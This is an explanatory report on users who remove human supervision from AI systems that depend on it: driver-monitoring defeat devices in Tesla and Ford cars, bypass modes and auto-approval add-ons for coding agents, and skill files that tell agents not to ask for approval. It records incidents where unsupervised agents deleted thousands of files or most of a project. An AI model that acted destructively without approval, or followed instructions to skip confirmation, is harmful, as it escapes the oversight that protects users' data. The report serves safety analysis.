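# Users who remove human supervision from AI systems that depend on it

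## What a supervised system assumes about its human

Some cars can steer themselves and hold their speed on a highway while the driver watches the road. Suppose one of them is travelling at 70 mph when a stopped car comes into view in its lane. An attentive driver brakes or changes lanes. With the same software and sensors on the same road, a car whose driver is asleep may well hit the stopped car at full speed.

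Ford designed the cruise control of its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. At that speed the sensors too easily mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily is also dangerous. One night in February 2024, a Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph. The Honda's driver died. Moments earlier, the driver of a Chevrolet had swerved into the next lane to avoid the same Honda. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for about 12 seconds, long enough for an attentive person to react. He was awake but looking at the navigation screen.

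A supervised system is an AI system whose developer can call it safe only by assuming that a person watches it and can correct it. The driving system BlueCruise is one example. Agents that write and run computer code often depend on the same assumption, as do tools that draft legal filings or suggest a suspect's identity. Some users deliberately remove the supervision by fooling the car's attention check, switching off the agent's requests for approval, or filing the draft unread. Doing so removes a step in the developer's argument that the system is safe.

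### The person as a premise

Engineers in hazardous industries write safety cases, documents that explain why they believe a system is safe. The practice grew out of disasters such as the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* gives a typical definition: a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case therefore covers a product only for a specified use and setting.

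A much simplified safety case for a car like the Mach-E (not Ford's own) might run as follows. The system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from moving traffic. It misses some hazards, including stationary vehicles when the car is travelling at highway speed. A driver is watching the road and can take over in time. Therefore the risk of a crash is acceptably low on highways with visible lane markings. The conclusion does not follow without the third step, which is a claim about a person.

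Part of the evidence for that claim comes from driver monitoring, the sensors and software that judge whether the driver is present and attentive. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system alerts drivers who look away from the road for five seconds. According to the NTSB, Ford designed it to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or impairment. So even before anyone tampers with it, the monitoring only partly supports the claim.

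Once the driver is removed, nobody has an argument that the car is safe. This does not prove that the car is unsafe, and how much danger the removal adds is a separate question.

### Cars and coding agents

The usual terms for automation in cars come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels, from no automation (Level 0) to full automation (Level 5). BlueCruise is at Level 2, partial driving automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for driving. In a summary chart, SAE International (2021) tells these drivers that they "must constantly supervise". At Level 3, the driver must take over when the system requests it. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to take over, though a Level 4 system works only under limited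 conditions.

The levels of driving automation mainly describe who has to notice trouble, not how well the car drives. BlueCruise lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, but it is still Level 2. *Driving Automation Definitions*, Newly Possible's plain-language guide to the standard, explains, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." The developer of a Level 2 system can leave the hardest cases to the driver, while the developer of a fully automated car has to show that it is safe without relying on one.

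Software has the same arrangement. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a computer, so it can delete files or change a live database. Many coding agents use permission prompts to ask for the user's approval before they act. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it stops before most actions that edit files, run system commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In the product's security documentation, Anthropic makes its assumption about the human explicit by telling users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval."

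A driver supervising an automated car has to spot danger unprompted and within seconds, perhaps after an hour in which nothing happened, whereas a coding agent asks the programmer a question and waits for the answer. The programmer's job ought to be easier, but after an hour of harmless prompts, people pay less attention and start approving them without reading. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls this "approval fatigue".

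Programmers can also switch the supervision off in the settings. Claude Code has a bypass mode, in which the agent acts with almost no permission prompts. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where a bad command can reach little of value. The safety case still holds for a user who runs the agent this way inside a container, because the container limits the damage that the human was there to prevent. On a laptop with access to a company's live database, nothing replaces the human's supervision. Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans have started with a middle option, automated review, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones in place of a human approver (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

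### Intended use, misuse and abuse

Whether a developer has to plan for unsupervised use depends partly on how that use is classified. *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes intended use as use in line with the information the manufacturer supplies, which includes sales material as well as labels and instructions. The EU's AI Act also includes promotional statements in its definition of "intended purpose", which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A company that advertises a car as driving itself may therefore widen the intended use beyond what its manual allows.

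Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that a developer should expect, given normal human behaviour. Misuse is unforeseeable if the manufacturer could not reasonably have known about or anticipated it. CEN and CENELEC class unforeseeable misuse as abuse, along with any use that the user knows is unlawful.

Deliberate removal of supervision fits these categories badly, because an act can be both deliberate and predictable. Some commuters, for example, will predictably dislike being nagged by their cars. CEN and CENELEC say that foreseeable misuse may be intentional, as long as the user acts in good faith and intends nothing unlawful. The AI Act's definition does not mention intent.

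Carmakers draw a different line, between foreseeable misuse and deliberate abuse. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international standard ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation. Its scope includes foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Its introduction also excludes intentional alterations to the system's operation. The final draft gave an example of feature abuse, fooling the check that a driver's hands are on the wheel, which GlobalSpec's *Road vehicles* still carries but the published scope omits. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, instead uses "abuse" to mean the use of a vehicle by a driver who is incapable of taking over when needed. By that definition, the sleeping driver is abusing the car whether or not the sleep was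 planned.

ISO's exclusion is reasonable as a division of labour, since a standard has to stop somewhere. It is a poor guide to what a developer should expect. CEN and CENELEC advise judging foreseeability from past use of similar products, accident information and common human behaviour. By that test a trick may be unforeseeable the first time someone tries it, but not after it has turned up in crash reports. And a developer who ships a bypass mode can hardly be surprised when people use it. (Foreseeability comes up again when courts divide fault.)

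### Removal, inattention and misunderstanding

Supervision also fails without anyone deciding to end it, as when the San Antonio driver gradually became inattentive. In the last 30 seconds before the crash, the car alerted him twice for looking away. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second in total, and his final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB found that he understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. He had come to rely on it anyway. The agency calls this overreliance, which means using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for.

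A different failure occurs when a user would supervise properly but misunderstands the product. A driver may believe a function is on when it is off, which is called mode confusion, or may simply lack information. Ford warned in the Mach-E manual that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not specifically tell owners that above 65 mph the car would not slow for a stationary vehicle, so an owner who had read the whole manual could still expect it to.

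In deliberate removal, the user knows the system needs supervision and acts to end it or fake it. A driver might install a defeat device, an object or modification that makes driver monitoring report an attentive driver when there is none. A programmer might turn on bypass mode on a work computer, outside a container. Deliberate removal is the subject here, and the other two failures, misunderstanding and inattention, are included for comparison. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clearer manual helps someone who has misunderstood the system, and a well-timed alert helps someone whose mind has wandered, but making the alert louder does not help when the user has deliberately silenced it.

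Overreliance and deliberate misuse can be hard to tell apart. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E on BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed two people. The driver had been drinking and had probably been using a phone in a way the NTSB thought likely to avoid distraction alerts. The agency described both overreliance and misuse, but it never interviewed her, so whether she meant to deceive the camera is unknown.

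### How much the human adds

A simple formula gives the size of what the user removes. Let h be the rate at which the system takes dangerous actions, and c the share of those actions that the human catches in time. Then:

residual harm rate = h × (1 − c)

Suppose a coding agent takes one dangerous action in every 1,000, and its user catches 90% of them. Over a million actions, the agent attempts 1,000 dangerous ones and the user stops 900, so 100 go through. Without the user, all 1,000 go through. The rate of harm rises tenfold even though the agent is no worse than before.

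The tenfold figure comes entirely from the 90%. Removing the human multiplies the residual rate by 1 ÷ (1 − c), and h drops out. With the same invented agent and users of varying quality:

| Share the human catches (c) | Harms per million actions with the human | Without the human | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 times |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 2 times |
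| 10% | 900 | 1,000 | 1.1 times |

Removing the user adds h × c harms per action, where h is the fraction of the agent's actions that are dangerous and c is the fraction of those that the user catches. The number of extra harms is therefore proportional to h, even though the ratio of harms without the user to harms with the user depends only on c. If the agent took one dangerous action in ten million, removing a user who catches 90% of them would multiply the harm by ten but add only nine harms per hundred million actions.

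The formula counts every missed action as one harm of the same size, but a human might catch the trivial mistakes and miss the disastrous one. It also assumes that h stays the same when the human leaves. A programmer who stops watching may give the agent longer and riskier jobs, which would raise h. Drivers may do the opposite, since research cited by the NTSB suggests that they disengage more in situations they consider less risky.

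Less obviously, the catch rate c can depend on h. The NTSB also cites a laboratory study in which people briefly viewed road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials. People see what they expect to see, and the supervisor of a system that rarely errs has little reason to expect an error. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better agent cuts h tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, while its user's catch rate falls from 90% to 40%. The residual rate then falls only from 10 to 6 per 100,000.

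Carmakers already estimate something similar to c. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, engineers rate how controllable a hazard is. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that class C2 means at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. That figure is a share of people, not of dangerous moments, and the article notes that the wider risk rating rests on many assumptions. Judging what a user gives up by removing supervision requires measuring c on the task in question, with the people who do it. When Anthropic ran such a test with paid testers, they caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that value, removing the human raises the rate of harm by about 16%, whereas at a c of 90% it would rise tenfold.

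## Drivers who defeat attention checks

Carmakers cannot measure attention directly, so they measure something an attentive driver normally does, such as holding the wheel or facing the road, and treat it as a sign that the driver is supervising. A driver who would rather not supervise can produce the same sign without paying attention.

The best-documented cases involve Tesla, which sells two partial driving automation systems. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also obey traffic signals and change lanes, but it still needs supervision despite its name.

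### Weights on the wheel

In 2018, Tesla's Autopilot monitored the driver by detecting the slight pull of a resting hand on the steering wheel. If the car detected no pull for long enough, it warned the driver to take hold. The time allowed varied with speed and other conditions. After an update in September 2016, Autopilot switched off if the driver ignored three warnings, according to Fortune's *Device That Fools Tesla's Autopilot Is in Government's Crosshairs*.

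The Autopilot Buddy was a $199 accessory that imitated the pressure of a hand on the wheel, which prevented many of Autopilot's warnings. Its seller advertised it as a "nag reduction device", but the disclaimers on the seller's website included one that it was for track use only. That disclaimer fit badly with the advertising, since a driver on a closed circuit has little use for a system that keeps the car in its lane on the highway. Car Throttle's *'Autopilot Cheat' Device Under Fire From NHTSA* describes it as hard to imagine why anyone would use the device on a track.

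In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The agency explained its reasoning in its *CONSUMER ADVISORY*. NHTSA regulates motor vehicle equipment, which includes accessories that people add to a car after buying it. The primary function of the company's device was to disable the warning to drivers who had let go of the wheel. The agency argued that without this safety feature, both the customer and other road users could be at risk. It based its argument on the product's purpose and mentioned no crash involving the device. The track-only disclaimer did not change its view.

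NHTSA gave the company until 29 June to certify that it had stopped all marketing, sales and distribution in the United States. Tesla said it supported the action. The seller stopped taking American orders and later listed the product as discontinued.

That dealt with one product, but drivers could improvise. Electrek's *Tesla drivers are getting caught sleeping on Autopilot* recounts how a witness in Los Angeles told NBC about a Tesla driver who appeared slumped over "with something tied around the steering wheel". The witness was in another car and could only infer what the object was for.

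### The empty seat in Texas

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a road in Spring, Texas, near Houston, hit a tree and burned, killing both men inside. Nobody was in the driver's seat when the emergency services arrived, and local police said they believed nobody had been there when the car crashed. If they were right, the men had removed human supervision entirely.

That same week, engineers at Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, tested whether a Tesla would drive with the driver's seat empty. They drove their own 2020 Model Y on a closed half-mile track at no more than 30 mph, with safety crews standing by. Jake Fisher, who ran the test, started Autopilot and then moved out of the driver's seat, leaving an object on the wheel in place of his hand. The car drove up and down the lane repeatedly and gave no warning. Fisher told Consumer Reports (2021) that Autopilot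 "couldn't tell if there was a driver there at all".

The car checked for a driver only through the steering wheel. It already had a weight sensor in the seat for the airbags and the seat-belt warning, and the engineers suggested that Tesla also use it for Autopilot. They thought that other manufacturers' cars might be open to the same abuse if they did not monitor the driver.

Two expert testers carried out the demonstration with one car. It showed that an owner could ride with the driver's seat empty, but not how many owners did. Consumer Reports stated that the test gave no specific insight into the Texas crash, though its article also quoted a constable who was "almost certain" that the seat had been empty. Ott (2021), in *Tesla can be tricked to drive with no one at the wheel*, reported the test alongside the authorities' statement that neither man was in the driver's seat at the time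 of the crash.

The authorities were wrong. In a preliminary report in May, NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause. In October, after examining the steering wheel and the car's data recorder, NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied and that an impact had damaged the wheel. Fortune (2023) reported the agency's final conclusion that the driver had hit the front airbag, bent the steering wheel and then apparently moved to the back seat, where rescuers found him. Home security video had shown both men getting into the front.

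Autopilot had not been driving either. It could not have worked on that street, which had no lane lines, and the NTSB found no sign that the owner had ever used it in that car. The car sped up from 39 to 67 mph just before the crash, according to Engadget's *NTSB*. Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters that the probable cause was speeding, alcohol impairment and failure to control the car.

The police correctly reported that the driver's seat was empty after the fire, but they wrongly inferred that it had been empty during the crash. The Consumer Reports test made this inference seem stronger than it was, because it showed that a Tesla could drive with nobody in the driver's seat, and people easily take a vivid demonstration that something can happen as evidence that it did.

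Tesla had an obvious interest in whether someone was driving, but its early statements were right. Two days after the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the data logs recovered so far showed Autopilot was not enabled. *Tesla Says Texas Crash Likely Had Someone In The Driver's Seat* (Ruffo, 2021) reported that a week later a Tesla vice president said the deformed steering wheel made an empty driver's seat unlikely. At that point, outsiders had only the conflicting accounts of Tesla and a constable. It took six months to establish from the physical evidence who sat where, and almost two years for the full account to appear. Anyone who listed crashes caused by missing drivers in the meantime would probably have put this one first.

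### From hands to eyes

The obvious remedy for weights on the steering wheel is to measure attention more directly. By April 2021, BMW, Ford, GM and Subaru were already selling cars with cameras that tracked the driver's eyes or head. Consumer Reports wanted such monitoring in every car that combines automated steering with adaptive cruise control. Tesla had cabin cameras in some of its cars but used them only to collect clips from just before a crash or an emergency stop. In late May 2021, the camera gained the ability to detect an inattentive driver while Autopilot was on, according to release notes posted by the owner of a new Model Y. Fisher thought this could be a major improvement if it worked.

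Five years later, sellers on Chinese e-commerce sites were offering plastic heads, about the size of a ping-pong ball, designed to make the cabin camera register a driver watching the road. Some had the face of the actor Dwayne Johnson. Some sellers called them "travel companions", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*. Others called them "dashboard decorations", and prices ran from about $20 to $50, according to Electrek's *Tesla's self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* (2026). Like the Autopilot Buddy's track-only disclaimer, these labels described an innocent use that probably few buyers intended.

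Many outlets reported the story in June 2026, but there is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests. InsideEVs and newmobility.news' *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (2026) both credit a single investigation by the magazine Wired. It is well established that the plastic heads were on sale, but much less clear how reliably they work, on which versions of Tesla's software, and for how long.

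American owners have also fooled the camera by hiding their eyes, blocking the lens or showing it a fake face. In one example from Lambert (2026), *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD*, a creator boasted in a caption that he had beaten "the eye tracking camera" while playing a video game all the way to his destination.

Electrek describes this as an arms race, and the history so far fits. Drivers used weights when the car measured force on the steering wheel, and doll heads when it checked for a face. Miami Herald's *People Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Tesla's Driver Monitoring System* likewise presents the dolls as successors to the weights. Each device works because the sensor measures a proxy for attention. A camera uses a better proxy, because facing the road is closer to watching it than touching the wheel is, but a face can still be imitated. Cheating also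 stayed cheap after the camera was introduced, since the dolls cost a fraction of the Autopilot Buddy's price.

Still, this pattern covers only two rounds, mostly at one carmaker, and it doesn't show that better sensors are pointless. A defeat device takes planning, and a driver who nods off unexpectedly won't have one ready. A camera may catch that driver even when a hand resting on the wheel satisfies the steering sensor. Tesla now tracks steering input as well as the eyes and head, so a driver may also have to fool several sensors at once.

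### How common is it?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many drivers defeat attention checks. The most widely circulated figure in 2026 came from NBC News, which in August identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. NBC also found 13 citations issued to California drivers (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives, and said "the taboo has fallen away" as the system has gotten better.

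The videos don't show whether 43 is a lot. Calculating a rate would require dividing the hours that people drove with nobody supervising by the total hours they drove with the system on, and the videos provide neither figure.

The 17 videos from 2026 barely constrain estimates of how many drivers sleep while using FSD. About 3.2 million Teslas in a current NHTSA investigation have FSD. Suppose that each video shows a different driver in one of those cars, and that nine others slept unfilmed for each one on video. That makes 170 drivers, or about 0.005% of the cars. If each video instead stands for 10,000 drivers, the total is 170,000, or about 5%, which would be a public danger rather than a curiosity.

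The sample is also skewed in more than one direction. A driver asleep on an empty road at night will probably never appear in a video, but Lambert describes owners who once hid this behaviour and now film it, caption it and post it for attention. If posting has become fashionable, the number of videos can rise while the number of sleeping drivers stays the same. The number of videos could also rise because more people own the cars.

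Some videos of Tesla drivers who appear to be asleep may be staged. When one spread in 2019, CNBC cautioned that it might be a hoax and noted that other owners had posted prank videos before, according to CleanTechnica (2019). Such pranks are weak evidence of how people drive when they aren't performing, though they are still risky, because a driver who shuts both eyes for the camera on a public road isn't supervising the car.

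A video of a sleeping driver also seldom shows whether the driver had fooled the monitoring or had dozed off without triggering it. It may not show which system was on, either. Carscoops could not tell whether a woman filmed nodding off in a Model X was using FSD or the older Autopilot. A driver who has defeated the camera to answer email looks much like any other driver from the next lane. So the 43 videos probably include people who used no defeat device, and they leave out most of the people who did.

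Police stops are better evidence about individual cases, because an officer has seen the driver and can ask questions. In November 2026, police in Ottawa stopped a Model Y driver whose eyes were closed and hands were off the wheel, and charged the driver C$490, according to *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026). Like videos, though, citations are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they depend on where the police happen to be and what they can see through a window.

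What the videos and citations do establish is that some people sleep, or pretend to, in moving Teslas, and that the monitoring does not always stop them. That was enough for Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, who wrote to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 9 September 2026. His questions, which Congressman Krishnamoorthi's office, in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), set out, go to the gaps in the evidence. He asked:

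- whether NHTSA knew of the videos and had assessed whether they pointed to a systemic problem with Tesla's monitoring
- what Tesla had told the agency about how often drivers disengage and how well its safeguards work
- how many crashes since January 2024 had involved inattentive or drowsy drivers using Autopilot or FSD
- how well the cabin camera performs when something blocks it or hides the driver's eyes
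- what findings would lead the agency to treat the monitoring as a safety defect.

Tesla is far better placed than a journalist searching social media to estimate how often drivers defeat attention checks, because its cars register when the system is on and what the monitoring detects. But its data would miss every driver who fooled the monitoring, because the car would have recorded that driver as attentive. A sound estimate would need an independent check on a random sample of trips.

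Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that Tesla had reportedly begun showing to tired drivers: "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." He accepted that a car might reasonably suggest driver assistance to an alert person who had briefly drifted out of lane. But he argued that drowsiness is different, because FSD needs continuous supervision and the car has just detected that the driver may be less able to provide it. His objection is strong, since FSD's safety depends on that supervision.

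In an earlier analysis, NHTSA concluded that Tesla's Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it took over. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to strengthen its attention checks. The agency's investigation of the 3.2 million cars with FSD instead concerns whether the system recognises poor visibility and warns the driver in time, so even a resulting recall might not answer Krishnamoorthi's questions.

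He requested a written response by 30 September. Tesla, the Transportation Department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The department may have answered him privately, but Fadilpasic's 23 November article about the letter, written nearly eight weeks after the deadline, mentioned no reply.

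## Coding agents left to run without approval

A programmer can usually stop supervising a coding agent by changing a setting that the agent's maker provides, whereas a driver has to get around the car's checks. The setting makes supervision easier to remove, but it also makes removals easier to count, because the maker can see which settings people use.

### One session, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop is sending duplicate receipts. The agent consists of a language model, which decides what to do next, and a program called the harness, which carries out the model's requests on the programmer's computer. The model asks to read some files and then proposes a command, such as one that runs the shop's tests. The harness checks the command against its rules, which may allow it, forbid it or call for a permission prompt. If the programmer approves,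 the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which proposes the next step. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent has the same access to the computer as its user.

Suppose the model proposes deleting some receipts from a live database that looks like a test one. A programmer who reads the approval prompt can refuse. But programmers can remove themselves from the cycle at several points, some long before the model proposes that command.

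Users can write a standing permission, a rule that lets the harness run matching commands without approval. The rule might cover only the shop's tests, or it might cover every command that starts Python. Because programs written in Python can delete files or send data over the network, the broader rule permits nearly everything. Users can also create standing permissions during a session by answering a prompt with "don't ask again".

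Bypass mode removes almost all approval prompts at once. An auto-approval add-on leaves the prompts on and clicks them for the user, so every command still has an approval even if nobody was present.

Some instruction files, which an agent loads along with its task, tell it not to ask for approval. They cannot turn off prompts that the harness enforces, but they can remove a check that the agent makes only because another instruction tells it to. A file can also tell the agent to run other programs with their own confirmation questions turned off.

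Finally, users can leave an agent running overnight. If approval prompts are on, the agent will stop at the first one and wait until morning, so users who want the work finished by then have to remove the prompts or replace them with another check. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight with automated review.

### An off switch from the developer

Tesla supported the regulator's action against the Autopilot Buddy, whereas Anthropic ships bypass mode itself. It does warn users: the option that turns the mode on has "dangerously" in its name, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running without prompts as "unsafe in most situations". The company presents bypass mode as one of two ways to avoid constant approval prompts. The other is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container, which takes work to set up and maintain.

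A carmaker would struggle to justify an equivalent switch for turning off human supervision, because a car on a public road always has other people around it, whereas an agent can run in a container. This also makes it impossible to tell from the setting alone whether a user has removed a needed safeguard or one that a container had already made unnecessary.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels for coding agents, based on how people use them. The same agent can be at the paper's Level 2 when a user approves each change and at Level 4 when it works unattended in the cloud. Under this scheme, a user who turns on bypass mode changes the agent's level. SAE driving levels don't depend on the driver's behavior, so BlueCruise remains at SAE Level 2 even if its driver is asleep.

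Not every developer lets users turn off approval requests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to turn this off. Across the five products, they found few options between frequent prompts and an automated review that users could barely inspect or control.

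When a coding tool has no working setting to turn off approval prompts, some users build or install workarounds. In *Any horizon for the always run/always accept bug fix?*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity complained that its "always run" setting did not stop the prompts. Updates kept breaking the automatic-approval add-ons this user had installed, and the user asked Google for one button to override everything. *[Feature Request] True YOLO Mode* reports that prompts still appeared after its writer had tried settings, an add-on and instruction files together. In *My AutoAccept now supports agent manager control and telegram remote control*, also on Google's forum, an add-on maker reported more than 63,000 installations and advertised a feature that lets people "give 10 agents commands and go away". The installation count is the seller's own, and some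 of those who installed the add-on may hardly have used it.

One add-on for OpenAI's agent Codex comes close to being a software defeat device. It presses the approval buttons for people who stay in approval mode instead of switching to Codex's full-access mode. Its Chrome Web Store listing, *Submit Auto-Clicker (Safe)*, advertises "the speed of full access with the safety of approvals" and suggests that users review code or get coffee in the meantime. But approvals provide safety because somebody reads each request before the command runs, which doesn't happen when the add-on clicks for a user who is getting coffee.

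### What the usage data show

Anthropic published figures on Claude Code in August 2026, with the settings data dated June:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.
- 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

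Many of the standing permissions were broad. Anthropic gives 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that cover a whole programming language, which it considers essentially equivalent in practice. The article doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. Nearly every rule-writer wrote a very broad rule in the first case, and about half did in the second. The article puts the growth at roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

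The 62% includes users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command as well as users who always work that way. The 25% is a better measure of full removal, but it counts sessions rather than people, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. It also leaves out jobs that run without a live user, and it does not separate sessions inside a container from sessions on an ordinary laptop. If 80% of the bypass sessions ran in containers, 5% of all interactive sessions would have had neither a human approver nor a container. If only 10% did, the figure would be 22.5%.

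Anthropic published these numbers in an article explaining why it was making automated review the default. They support its case, since little is lost by replacing prompts that people have already switched off. Still, they come from the company's own product records, and nobody outside has better data. They cover the months before the default changed, so the share of sessions in bypass mode may have fallen since.

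An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how this habit develops among people who had signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it on about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with about 9% for experienced users.

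Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, and a user who turns off approval prompts but keeps watching has not removed human supervision.

However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous command is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, although "excessive" might cover a few cases. A bad command can also finish before anyone reacts. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a user's files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026.

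The rise from 20% to 40% does not show that experience makes people more trusting, either. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been less patient with approval prompts from the start. The prompts were also on by default, so every user began with them and could only reduce them.

Long unattended runs were still rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, though the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In separate data on about a million agent actions through Anthropic's API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A language model classified the actions, and it could not see what customers' systems did with them afterwards. If the figure is roughly right, the risk from unapproved actions is concentrated in a small number of them.

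Some programmers seem to adjust their supervision to the risk. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 20.6% approved requests by default, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. One interviewee who sometimes goes straight to bypass mode explained that otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media and relied on self-reports, so the survey is better evidence of how programmers think they ought to supervise than of how they do.

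### How often automatic approval plays a part in damage

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products and include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated damage. The researchers left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its output.

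User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, in 31 the user had seen a prompt that gave too little information to judge, and a few involved both. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports and the harness in 218, with some reports counted under more than one cause. Zhong and colleagues describe one user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

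Automatic approval played a part in about 28% of the reports. Whether it makes damage more likely depends on how much agent work runs that way, which the study did not measure. If the share is 10%, automatically approved work produces reports about 3.4 times as often as other work; if it is 50%, about 0.4 times as often. The 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode is an unreliable estimate of this share because it comes from a single product in a later period. Public reports are also a selective sample, since people post about disasters, and those who knowingly turned off the safeguards may prefer to keep quiet.

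The 31 uninformative prompts suggest a limit on how much the human could have helped. A prompt shows a command's text but not its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves anything hidden in the script. Even a careful reader might approve such a request, so the catch rate c depends partly on what the prompt reveals. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the September loss to a Windows feature that makes a folder in one place appear in another. A person who saw only a command to delete the first folder could easily have missed that.

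### Instructions not to ask

Users can also end up with an unsupervised agent without choosing to. Programmers share "skills", packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million distinct English skill files from public GitHub repositories. They looked for lines that loosen human oversight, such as an instruction to publish a release without confirmation, and lines that tighten it, such as an instruction never to publish one without confirmation.

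The two examples share most of their words, so a keyword search cannot tell them apart. The researchers used 36 phrase patterns to find candidate lines, classified 2,097 of them by hand, with a language model as a second rater for part of the set, and trained software to classify the rest. They found at least one loosening line in 5.8% of the skills (about 88,000) and at least one tightening line in 16.9%. About 70% of the loosening lines applied unconditionally, not just in specific cases such as automated tests.

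Tightening is thus more common, but among skills with similar amounts of oversight language, those that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator privileges had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a line that loosens oversight. These are roughly the skills where a human check would be most useful and, presumably, where waiting for one is most annoying. Sanko and Tian regard most of the loosening lines as conveniences rather than attacks.

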